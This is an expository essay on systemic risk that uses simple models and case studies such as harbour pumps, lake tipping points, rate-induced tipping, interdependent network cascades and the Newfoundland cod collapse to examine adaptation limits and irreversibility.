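Suppose the town's boats can unload only when the water in an enclosed basin is exactly 10 cm above a mark. Storms can raise the water by 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 cm, which makes nine possible disturbances. The pumps have three settings, which lower the water by 0, 30 or 60 cm. The harbour master can therefore bring the water to the right level after surges of 10, 40 and 70 cm, but not after the other six.

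At any one setting, two different surges leave two different levels, so each setting can bring only one surge to the level the boats need. Three settings can therefore handle at most three of the nine surges, whichever settings the harbour master chooses. With three settings, the nine surges must produce at least 9/3 = 3 different levels, and guaranteeing a single level takes nine settings.

The alternative is to reduce the variety of the surges before they reach the pumps. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes such buffering in the formula

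V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the number of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that a passive buffer removes. If a salt marsh evens out the surges so that they reach the basin at only three different heights, K is log 3. The right-hand side is then log 9 − log 3 − log 3 = 0, the logarithm of one, so three well-chosen settings can be enough.

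Meeting the law's minimum does not guarantee success, because the harbour master also has to know which surge is coming and have time to change the setting. Counting disturbances is harder outside a harbour. An analyst can treat "flood" as one disturbance or as fifty, and a high wall deals with all fifty if the only aim is dry streets. Still, the law explains why cutting spare capacity can be dangerous even when it saves money every year. A council that closes the second road out of town because hardly anyone uses it has removed a response, and the loss will not show until a disturbance makes that road necessary.

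### Soft and hard limits

The IPCC glossary defines an adaptation limit as the point at which adaptive action can no longer protect someone's objectives, or a system's needs, from intolerable risks. The limit is soft if options may exist but are not currently available, and hard if no adaptive action is possible.

Newtok, a Yup'ik village of about 350 people in western Alaska, ran into a soft limit. Thawing ground and a river that eroded roughly 20 metres of land a year were destroying the village. Residents began planning a move in 1994 and chose a site on higher ground about 15 kilometres away. Congress approved the necessary land exchange in 2003. But the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that moving would cost 80 to 130 million dollars, far more than the villagers could afford, and no federal agency was responsible for leading a relocation. The first families moved in 2019 and the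 last in 2024, thirty years after planning began.

The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, reached a hard limit to adaptation. It lived only on a low coral island of a few hectares between Australia and Papua New Guinea. Seawater repeatedly washed over the island, and between 2004 and 2014 the area of leafy plants, which gave the animals food and shelter, shrank by about 97%. The animals had no higher ground and could not reach other land. A fisherman saw the last one in 2009, searches in 2014 found none, and Australia declared the species extinct in 2019.

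That limit was hard for the animals, but for a while it was soft for the people responsible for them, who could have bred some in captivity if they had acted sooner. So anyone claiming a limit has to say whose actions count, and when. Under the working definition, even a soft limit meets the adaptation clause if the missing money or legal authority will arrive too late. Hard limits seem to be most common in nature so far. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022) reports the IPCC's finding that many natural systems are near the hard limits of their capacity to adapt.

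### The circularity objection

In both cases the limit is obvious in hindsight, but a sceptic can object that no one sees it beforehand. If people judge whether a town had enough adaptive capacity by whether it survived, the term is consistent with any outcome, so it can't be used to predict which towns will fail.

One way to measure adaptive capacity before a disturbance is to count its ingredients, such as money, skills and working institutions. Indices of national readiness, including readiness for AI, do this. The count helps only if somebody has already shown that these ingredients matter for the disturbance in question. It can also be misleading, because a system can become more adaptive and more brittle at once, as the OECD's *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* points out. Its example is investment markets, which keep adjusting to shocks while their growing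 complexity and risk-taking make a general collapse more likely.

According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so observers can measure its weakness while it is still working.

### How slow recovery would give a warning

Suppose a system recovers from a small disturbance at a rate k, so that a fraction e^(−k) of the disturbance remains after one unit of time. That fraction is also the correlation between successive measurements taken one unit of time apart, so the correlation rises as recovery slows.

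Slow recovery also makes fluctuations larger, because new shocks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. Random shocks of strength s add s² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times the variance. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the same two formulas. When k falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.82.

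The earlier lake equation, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows when such a warning would come. Near the clear state, the lake recovers at rate k = 3x² − 1, and it tips when the conditions, h, fall to −0.385.

| Conditions (h) | Recovery rate (k) | Variance, in units of s² | Correlation between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −0.27 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −0.35 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| −0.38 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

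By the time k has halved from 2 to 1, conditions have moved 70% of the way to the tipping point. Most of the relative rise in variance comes in the last 30%. If conditions worsen steadily, the clearest signal therefore comes late, and a manager who waits for it has little time left to act.

Even a perfect measurement of k would answer only part of the objection. Walker and colleagues warn that return time misses some of the ways a system can fail, because it does not show how far away the threshold is. They note that the healthy temperature of the human body is very close to the lethal one, yet strong regulation keeps most people from reaching it. A system can therefore recover quickly even when it is close to its threshold. Also, k describes how well a system holds its present state, which is closer to resilience than to adaptive capacity. A town that takes longer to reopen after each successive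 flood is losing resilience in its current location, but it may still have the money and political will to move.

### Where the warning worked and where it failed

The best evidence for it comes from lakes. Starting in 2008, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to Peter Lake in Michigan, where smaller fish had controlled the food web. They left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. In 2011 they reported that warning signals had appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

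Michael Pace and colleagues then tested whether such a warning comes early enough to act on, in an experiment published in 2017. They fertilised Peter Lake until the indicators crossed limits set in advance, and then stopped. The algae soon declined, while another lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. The warning came early enough in this experiment, but conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew which change to expect, measured the lake intensively and could stop fertilising it at once.

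The result for honeybees was much worse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first checked whether theory predicts a signal. In their models, a colony dies out once the death rate of its foraging bees passes a critical value, and its recovery from disturbances should slow down beforehand. In simulations, records of 10,000 days (about 27 years) were long enough for the signals to reach statistical significance, but the records that beekeepers can realistically collect are usually too short or too sparse.

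The team then analyzed temperatures inside real hives. Rising trends appeared, but they hardly separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a weak one. Part of the problem is that temperature only loosely tracks a colony's strength. The theory applied to the bees, so this was a fair test, and the warning was still of little use.

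### Missed alarms and false alarms

Some collapses should give no such warning even in theory. Proverbio and colleagues list sudden shocks and rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Size and complexity can also hide the signal. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a complex system the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a rising correlation works as a warning only if the measured quantity strongly reflects the part of the system that is about to tip.

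The same review describes a cause of false alarms. If successive shocks become more alike, for example because bad weather comes in longer spells, variance and correlation can both rise even when no tipping point is near.

Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, found a more general cause, which is that influence in many systems runs mostly one way. Suppose that the town's tax revenue x depends on its number of tourists y, while tourists pay no attention to tax revenue:

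dx/dt = −x + cy + shocks
dy/dt = −y + shocks

Each quantity recovers from its own shocks at a rate of 1, and the shocks are equally strong. If c is zero, the correlation between successive measurements of revenue is 0.37. If c rises to 2.83 because the town comes to depend on tourism, the variance of its revenue rises fivefold and the correlation rises to 0.66. Both recovery rates are still 1 and the model has no tipping point, but an observer who saw these increases would suspect that the town was close to one.

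Troude and colleagues prove that the standard warning signs can all appear in this way in stable systems, and they find evidence of such dynamics in brain recordings from epileptic seizures. They also show that systems with more than one variable pass through a phase of this kind before any tipping point, which makes them look closer to tipping than they are. The warning signs may still indicate danger even when the system is not about to tip. In the example, a bad tourist season now hurts the town's budget much more than before, which the council would want to know.

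### Whether it holds for social systems

The evidence on people is thinner and mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found signs of slowing in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. That is a high detection rate, but a usable warning must also produce few false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 students drop out, and that the signal appears in 88 of them and in 30% of the other 900. Then 358 students would be flagged, and only about a quarter of them would drop out. That might be accurate enough to justify a friendly phone call to each flagged student, but it would not justify an intervention as drastic as closing a bank.

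In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined major stock market crashes and found no sign that markets recovered more slowly from small shocks before them, although prices did become more variable. They concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points of the kind the theory describes. Rising variability might still be a useful sign of risk, but it can't show that a market is losing its ability to recover.

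Recovery is also hard to measure in societies. A town may have five serious floods in a decade, each different from the last, which is far too few to estimate a recovery rate. Another difficulty is that people react to warnings. If a bank supervisor announced that a bank was recovering from shocks more slowly than before, depositors might start the run that the supervisor feared.

Testing the responses directly may be more practical. A town can practice evacuating its hospital, and a water company can run its pumps by hand for a day. Such drills show whether a particular response is still possible and how long it takes, but not how the town would handle an emergency it had not thought to rehearse.

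## How size, speed and simultaneous failures exceed adaptive capacity

A system may be unable to adapt to a change because the change is too large or too fast, or because several things fail at once. A single storm surge might destroy more of the coastal town than residents can ever rebuild. The sea might rise faster than they can raise their houses, although they could have managed the same rise over a longer period. Or a moderate flood might come in the same month as a bank failure and a fuel shortage, when the people and money that would normally help are needed elsewhere.

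### One large shock

In the earlier lake equation, dx/dt = h + x − x³, a shock is too large if it pushes the lake past the unstable point. At h = 0, the clear lake rests at x = 1 and the unstable point is at 0, so the lake can absorb any shock smaller than 1. At h = −0.3, the resting point has fallen only to 0.79, but the unstable point has risen to 0.34, so a shock of 0.45 is enough to tip the lake. At h = −0.38, a shock of 0.11 is enough.

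Smaller shocks can add up if they come close together. At h = 0 the lake can survive a shock of 0.6, which takes x down to 0.4. A second shock of 0.6 tips the lake if it comes within about 0.54 units of time, before x has climbed back to 0.6. If it comes later, the lake recovers from both. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* describes this effect of repeated shocks, and calls the asteroid impact that caused a mass extinction about 66 million years ago the most remarkable case of a single shock.

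### Change that comes too fast

Suppose the town's buildings start 40 cm above flood level and residents can raise them by 2 cm a year for as long as they need to. The town can then adapt to any sea level, provided the sea rises slowly enough. If it rises by a metre over a century, residents keep up easily. If it rises by a metre in 25 years, the town falls 2 cm further behind each year and floods after 20 years.

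Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, analysed this kind of failure, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. One of their examples is the equation

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, L is an outside condition and m is a positive constant. If L stays fixed, the system rests at x = −L − √m and returns there after small disturbances. If x rises above the threshold at x = −L + √m, it grows without limit. Raising L lowers both points by the same amount, so the gap between them is always 2√m and no level of L is dangerous in itself.

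Now let L rise at a steady rate r. The quantity y = x + L gives the system's position relative to the moving conditions, and it changes at the rate

dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

If r is less than m, the system settles at y = −√(m − r). This is slightly closer to the threshold than its normal resting point, so the system follows the change with a constant lag. If r is greater than m, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the system cannot settle and eventually runs away. The critical rate is m because the system moves back towards its resting point at a speed of m − y², which is at most m.

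The lag grows slowly at first and then very fast. With m = 1, the lag is 0.29 at half the critical rate, 0.5 at three quarters and 0.9 at 99%. A system can therefore appear to cope well at a speed not far below the one that will destroy it.

In this model L rises forever, but most real changes eventually stop. Suppose m = 1, the system starts at rest, and L rises by 4 and then stays constant. The system recovers if y is below 1 when L stops rising.

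| Rate of change (r) | Time taken | y when the rise ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.71 | Recovers |
| 0.8 | 5 | −0.45 | Recovers |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 0.27 | Recovers |
| 2 | 2 | 2.69 | Runs away |

The total change is the same in every row. For a rise of 4, the critical rate is about 1.5. This is higher than m because a change only slightly faster than m ends before it carries the system over the threshold. If L rises by less than 2 in total, even an instant jump leaves the system on the safe side of the threshold.

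Analysts can use the same reasoning to test a system before anything goes wrong. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) compares a system's current resting point with where its threshold will be after the change. If the resting point is on the wrong side of that future threshold, a fast enough change will tip the system. The paper illustrates this with a ball in a valley while the whole landscape slides sideways. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley, but if it moves quickly, the hilltop passes underneath the ball, which then rolls down the other side.

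Size and speed also interact. If a shock has just pushed the system to y = 0.5, the fastest steady rise it can survive falls from 1 to 0.75, according to Ashwin and colleagues' formula. A town that has just had a bad flood can't keep up with a rise in sea level it could have managed the year before.

### Where rate-induced tipping may occur

Ritchie and colleagues find the same behaviour in models of a population of plant-eating animals, a power grid and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep western Europe mild. Fresh water from melting ice weakens this circulation by making northern water less dense, so less of it sinks. In their model, the circulation weakens slightly when the inflow of fresh water increases slowly, but collapses completely when it increases by the same amount quickly. More detailed climate models have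 also produced collapses that depend on how fast conditions change.

The best real case that Ritchie and colleagues give is a near miss. In July 1990 millions of people in England watched their team's World Cup semi-final against West Germany. The grid operators had prepared for a surge in demand when the match finished, but had not planned for extra time and penalties. When it finally ended, demand rose so quickly that the controllers had too little time to react, and the country came close to a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the speed of the rise, more than its peak, was the limiting factor. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it with a slower surge.

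Most of the evidence for rate-induced tipping comes from well-understood mathematics and many simple models, with few clear cases outside them. The newest studies also rely on models. *Rate-induced tipping in a coral reef ecosystem* (2026) uses a model to show that an increase in fishing that looks gradual to people can still be too fast for the reef, making fish and coral collapse and algae bloom.

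Tipping caused by the speed of a change is not always permanent. In a 2019 model of predators and prey, rapid habitat loss made both populations crash, but they later recovered from near zero. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, regard that recovery as an artefact, because very small populations in nature usually die out. They added a minimum density below which the prey cannot sustain itself, which made extinction a stable state. In one of their examples, an index of habitat scarcity could rise by 0.01 per average predator lifetime without harm, but at 0.03 both species died out for good. The critical rate was about 0.019. The working definition requires both tipping, which here depended on the speed of the change, and an inability to return, which depended on the minimum density.

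Slowing or reversing a dangerous change may not always keep a system from tipping. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) concludes that slowing a change may not help much in some networks of interacting species, because only a rate close to zero would prevent collapse. Ritchie and colleagues show that reversing a dangerous trend too abruptly can also tip certain systems.

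### How fast a species can evolve

Evolutionary biology also has a critical rate. Suppose that the best body size for a bird shifts by a fixed amount each generation as the climate changes, and that the population's average size lags behind it. When the lag is larger, selection more strongly favours the birds nearest the new optimum, so the average moves faster, but more birds also die or fail to breed.

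In a simplified version of the model that Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch published in 1995, the average moves by gd/V per generation and the population grows at the rate R − d²/(2V). Here g is the heritable variance in body size, V measures how forgiving the environment is of birds with the wrong size, and R is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population. To keep up, the population needs a lag of d = kV/g. To avoid shrinking, it needs a lag of no more than √(2RV). Putting the two together gives the fastest change it can follow:

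k = g√(2R/V)

If body size has a standard deviation of 1, with g = 0.3, V = 20 and R = 0.4, the limit is 0.06 standard deviations per generation. Doubling the heritable variance doubles the limit, while doubling the growth rate raises it by only 41%. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) add in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that extinction usually follows quickly once change exceeds the limit, because a shrinking population also loses genetic variation and so evolves even more slowly.

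Bürger and Lynch thought that typical species could sustain a rate of change of at most about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, and that the limit might be as low as 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade tested this in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025) by simulating almost 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from studies of wild species. Only about 5% survived indefinitely, and the median population died out after 141 generations. The researchers put the limit at 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation or less.

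In field records, nearly all of birds, 25 populations were nesting or arriving earlier as the climate warmed. Their median shift was 2.2% of a standard deviation a year. If a generation lasts two to four years, that is 4.4% to 8.8% per generation, already above the limit. A species that appears to be keeping up with the climate could therefore be falling further behind every year.

However, the limit applies only to genetic change, and birds can also lay earlier in a warm spring without it. For great tits, one model puts the maximum tolerable warming at 0.028°C a year without this flexibility and at nearly 0.5°C a year with it. The world is warming by about 0.02°C a year. A critical rate can therefore depend heavily on which kinds of adaptation an analyst counts. Pagel and colleagues doubt that such flexibility will always be enough, since it can have disadvantages and biologists know little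 about how it works in extreme conditions.

### Networks that depend on each other

The failure of one part can also overwhelm a system by removing the support that other parts need to cope. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) shows how two such networks fail together.

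Their model has two networks with the same number of nodes, linked at random within each network. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and it fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main body of its own network. The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail at random, along with their partners. These failures cut off other nodes in the first network, whose partners then fail too. That cuts off more nodes in the second network, and so on until the failures stop or no nodes are left.

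For a single random network, the share of nodes still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

where p is the share that survives the initial failure and k is the average number of links per node. The term in brackets is the chance that a node still has a link to the main body. In the two-network model, a node and its partner must both be connected, so the term is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

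With four links per node, the results are as follows.

| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when fewer than 25% of its nodes survive the initial failure. The dependent pair collapses when fewer than about 61% survive, and just before that point nearly a third of the nodes are still working. A manager who had watched the pair lose 20% and then 35% of its nodes would have little reason to expect it to collapse completely at 40%.

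Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for the same average number of links, a pair of interdependent networks is more fragile when some nodes have many more links than others. Such hubs help hold a single network together after random failures, but in an interdependent pair a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

The model deliberately assumes harsh conditions. Every node depends completely on one partner, nobody repairs anything, and no node has a backup such as a hospital generator, so the figure of 61% is not an estimate for any real power grid. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up that illustrates the problem with power stations and their servers, also covers networks that depend on each other only in part. In the same year, Roni Parshani, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed that if enough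 nodes can work without their partners, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. Backup power can therefore change the kind of failure a society faces as well as its size.

The time between failures also affects whether a system can adapt. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* distinguishes cascades in which all the parts tip almost together from those in which a slow part stays in its old state long after its neighbour has tipped. In the slow kind, people may have years to repair the first part or protect the next. If the failures take seconds, any protection has to be in place beforehand.

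### Synchronous failure

Systems can also fail together because they are under strain at the same time. In 2015 the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues used the term "synchronous failure" for crises in which several systems break down at once. They described three patterns that can combine to cause such a crisis: a stress that builds for years and ends in a sudden shift, several stresses that converge on the same system, and a failure that spreads through a network. Their main examples came from 2008 and 2009, when a financial crisis coincided with sharp swings in energy and food prices. They blamed three long-term trends: the growing scale of human activity relative to the planet's resources, denser and faster connections, and declining diversity in the systems people rely on.

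In later work, Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish slow stresses from the triggers that set off a crisis. A stress, such as rising debt or soil loss, builds up over years and is often measurable. A trigger, such as a bank failure or a drought, is sudden and hard to predict. In the lake equation, a stress lowers h and a trigger pushes x. A push of 0.5 does no lasting harm at h = 0 but tips the lake at h = −0.3, so the push alone explains little of the collapse.

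A shared stress can make simultaneous crises far more likely. Suppose a country has a one in twenty chance each year of a banking crisis, and the same chance of a failed harvest and of a fuel shortage. If these are independent, all three happen in the same year about once in 8,000 years. Now suppose the world economy is under severe strain in one year out of ten, which raises each chance to 41%, and that in other years each is only 1%. The average chance of each crisis is still one in twenty, so a planner who looked at each risk separately would see no difference, but all three now happen in the same year about once in 145 years.

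Simultaneous failures reduce adaptive capacity because systems usually recover with help from outside. A flooded town borrows pumps from its neighbours, and a country with a failed harvest buys grain abroad. If the neighbours are also flooded, or the exporters have had a drought, that help isn't available, and a disaster that would have been manageable alone may exceed the system's capacity to adapt.

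It is often hard to tell afterwards whether one failure caused the next or a common stress caused them all. During the Arab Spring of 2010 and 2011, protests began locally and then spread across a large region, skipping some countries. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* cites work that treats this as a cascade from country to country, but also notes that several loosely connected countries may have tipped because of a shared pressure such as rising food prices. Cutting the links between countries would help in a pure cascade but would do little about food prices. Since almost any society has some debt, inequality or environmental damage, an analyst can almost always find a stress after a crisis. The stress-trigger model is therefore testable only if the analyst measures the stresses beforehand and predicts which places they make more vulnerable.

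### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim makes a much bolder claim about simultaneous failures. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that some shock will almost certainly cause complete collapse.

He presents it as an addition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have little power to prevent crimes, no authority can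 make states cooperate, and some people have destructive motives.

Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. The white and grey balls might be enough, because each new technology depends on earlier ones and the whole structure becomes harder to keep up. His simplest model is a system that needs all of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

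1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

A system with 50 necessary parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, has a 39.5% chance of failing. With 100 such parts, the chance is 63%.

Manheim needs six premises to get from there to the collapse of civilisation. The first three concern fragility in individual systems, and the other three explain how that fragility could bring about the collapse.

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or communications, new technology keeps making things more efficient at the expense of resilience.
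2. Economic growth does not make resources so plentiful that people can easily afford robust systems.
3. Fragility is hard to spot, so some failures come as a surprise.
4. People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones, because of lock-in or because no simpler ones exist any more.
5. Failures are rare enough that society builds far beyond what it can maintain or replace before a failure reveals the problem.
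6. Failures set off other failures, or many systems rely on the same thing.

The last premise has the best evidence. For example, carmakers tried to protect themselves by buying metallic paint from several suppliers, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all the suppliers got their pigment from the same factory. Manheim also gives a good economic reason to expect firms to spend less on safety than society would want. A firm can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure costs the rest of society much more.

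The premise about rare failures is more surprising. It implies that a moderate effort to prevent failures could make the final collapse worse, since people would keep adding complexity during the long quiet periods. That could happen, but frequent small failures would have the opposite effect, because they would show people where they depend too much on one thing. Manheim would have to show that warnings stay rare while the danger grows, and his examples don't establish that.

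Much also depends on the word "indefinitely". Even if fragility never increased, a constant 0.1% annual chance of collapse would give a 63% chance over 1,000 years and more than 99.99% over 10,000. So collapse becomes nearly certain in the long run unless the annual risk keeps falling. Manheim adds the claim that technology raises this risk. Whether it does depends on how people build their systems.

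### Fault-tolerant computers as a counterexample

Manheim himself offers the best counterexample, which is modern computer networks. They contain huge numbers of parts that fail all the time, yet they keep working because engineers designed them to. Data centres store copies of each file on several disks, and networks send traffic around broken connections. He accepts that this kind of computing arguably improves both efficiency and robustness, although his first premise is that most technology doesn't.

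Complexity does not by itself make a system fragile, because backups can greatly reduce the risk of failure. If each of the 50 parts has a backup that also fails 1% of the time, and the two fail independently, the formula gives about a 0.5% chance that the whole system fails, down from 39.5%.

Manheim replies that engineers often install only enough backups for the faults they expect, which leaves the system exposed to faults they did not foresee. Copies of the same software also share the same bugs. If one failure in ten disables both a part and its backup, the 50-part system has about a 5% chance of failing. That is ten times the chance with independent backups, though still far below the 39.5% chance without backups. In ecosystems, by contrast, different species often do the same job, so a disease that kills one may spare the others.

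The CrowdStrike outage, which happened after Manheim wrote, fits both sides of the argument. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. As Manheim would predict, ordinary backups were of little use where they ran the same software. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, technicians repaired most of the machines within days, and many companies learned how much they relied on a supplier they had hardly considered.

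Fault-tolerant computing thus shows that fragility need not grow with complexity, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that fragility will grow in some critical systems unless people pay to prevent it. Manheim says this weaker claim is enough for systemic risk, and it leads to different remedies from Bostrom's. Stricter policing might stop someone from building a bomb, but it wouldn't reduce every carmaker's dependence on the same pigment factory. Such dependence calls for spare capacity, varied suppliers and software, and research into technologies that fail less badly.

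## Whether both conditions are needed, and how they relate to catastrophic and existential risk

Each of the definition's two main conditions would cover too much by itself. The spread of electricity is irreversible, but societies have adapted to it, and many crises that overwhelmed a system ended within a few years. The conditions are also connected, because a system that loses its ability to respond may be unable to recover from damage it could once have repaired.

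### A water network that loses its repair crew

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to work out when people can keep a changing system within acceptable limits. Its main concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one available course of action keeps the system within those limits indefinitely (*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, 2017). From any state outside the kernel, the system will leave the limits in a finite time, even under the most severe control (*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, 2021).

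A town's leaking water pipes can serve as an example. Suppose that the number of leaks changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

Here x is the number of leaks in hundreds. Escaping water washes away the soil that supports the pipes, so existing leaks cause new ones at a rate a. Repairs change x at a rate u, which cannot go below −c because the crew can repair at most c hundred leaks a year. Households lose water pressure at 200 leaks, so x must stay below 2.

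If the crew works at full capacity, the number of leaks changes at the rate ax − c, so it falls when x is below c/a and rises when x is above c/a. At exactly c/a, the crew can hold the number steady but not reduce it. The viability kernel therefore ends at c/a, provided that c/a is below 2.

Let a = 1, and suppose the town has 60 leaks and a crew that can repair 100 a year. The kernel extends to 100 leaks, so the network is safe, and the crew could fix every leak in about 11 months. Then half the crew retires and nobody replaces them. The kernel shrinks to 50 leaks. The town still has 60 leaks and no storm or earthquake has hit it, but the network will fail in about 2.7 years however hard the remaining crew works.

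The town can still save the network by restoring the crew to its old size during the first 1.6 years, until the network reaches 100 leaks. After two years the network has 124 leaks and needs a crew that can repair more than 124 a year. The loss of capacity has made the damage irreversible for a crew that could once have repaired it in less than a year. Households have had water all this time, so they may not have noticed anything.

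Even a full crew has to start work in time, because 60 leaks become 100 in about six months if it does nothing. A system inside the kernel has at least one course of action that lets it survive, but someone still has to follow it.

The model is very simple and leaves out outside help. If the government sent crews that could repair 250 leaks a year, they could clear even 200 leaks in about 1.6 years. The failure would be irreversible for a town that had to rely on itself, but not for one supported by a rich and well-organised state.

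### How to measure recovery

A system that has left the kernel will fail, but it may still recover afterwards. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) assigns a cost to that recovery. The paper models a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus in the water must stay below a maximum to keep the lake clear, and the farms must use at least a minimum amount of phosphorus to stay profitable. A manager can change how much the farms use, but only at a limited speed.

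Martin gives each state of the system a cost. The cost is zero if the manager can keep the lake clear and the farms profitable throughout. It is finite if either condition fails for a while but the manager can restore it before a deadline, and infinite if the manager cannot. Resilience is the inverse of the cost after the worst expected disturbance. If the cost is the number of years the lake stays murky, a lake that takes four years to clear has a resilience of 1/4, and one that cannot clear before the deadline has a resilience of zero.

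The working definition fits this framework well. The limits on the lake and the farms define the essential functions, the manager's options are the adaptive capacity, and the deadline and cost correspond to those in the irreversibility clause. A change meets both conditions if it moves the system from a state with zero cost to one with infinite cost. If the new cost is finite but nonzero, adaptation has failed for a time, but people can still restore the system.

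In Martin's results, both the size of the kernel and the best way to recover depend on people. The kernel grows if the manager can cut phosphorus faster, so a town council that takes ten years to pass a rule has a smaller safe region than one that takes two. The best way to recover depends on what the farmers will accept. If they refuse to lose any money, the manager can only cut phosphorus to the lowest profitable level and wait, which clears the lake from some starting points but not from others. If they accept temporary losses, the manager can cut further until the lake clears, which happens sooner, and then let them use more again.

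However, Martin's framework considers only whether people can restore a lost function, so within it every irreversible loss is also a failure to adapt. The two conditions are distinct only if irreversibility refers to the change itself and adaptation refers to what the system can still do afterwards, which is how the working definition uses the terms.

### Testing the conditions on real cases

If the conditions are independent, there should be real examples of every combination.

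| | The system adapted | The change overwhelmed the system |
|---|---|---|
| **People cannot undo the change in time at a bearable cost** | Electricity | The collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery; the loss of the Eyak language |
| **People can undo it** | Leaded petrol and CFCs, as technologies | The 2008 financial crisis, in most countries |

Under a definition based on irreversibility alone, almost all successful infrastructure would count as a systemic disaster. No rich country, for example, could give up electricity within a few years without intolerable harm, because water pumps, hospitals, payments and food storage depend on it and few people still have the equipment or skills to manage without it. But societies reorganised themselves around electricity over several decades and now perform their essential functions better than before.

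Some systems, such as electricity, are safe only as long as people keep managing them. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, call a state a "shelter" if the system stays acceptable there without management. In a "backwater", people can keep the system acceptable forever, but only by managing it repeatedly, and they can no longer reach a shelter. Their extreme example is a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature in minute detail and cannot stop, because it has changed the ecosystem irreversibly.

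A society can adapt to an irreversible change and still face a new systemic risk because of it. A country that runs on electricity, for example, has adapted to it but can't easily go back to living without it. When Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power on 28 April 2025, trains stopped and many phones went dead, but operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. A blackout of several months would be much harder to withstand.

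The 2008 crisis overwhelmed the banks, which could not have kept lending and making payments without enormous help from governments and central banks. Most countries recovered. In the United States, unemployment rose from 5% at the end of 2007 to 10% in October 2009 and was back at 5% by late 2015. Greece is an exception, since its economy shrank by about a quarter and was still smaller in 2024 than in 2008. The classification also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the central banks, one could say that it adapted, since lending in a panic is part of their job.

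The cod fishery off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada, is a clearer case of both conditions. Catches of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1992, with the stock close to collapse, the government closed the fishery, expecting the closure to last two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It did not reopen a commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Thirty-two years is most of a working life, so the loss was irreversible for the people who had fished there. The change overwhelmed the cod fishery and the villages that depended on it, but the province's fishing industry as a whole adapted, as many boats switched to crab and shrimp, which brought in a lot of money.

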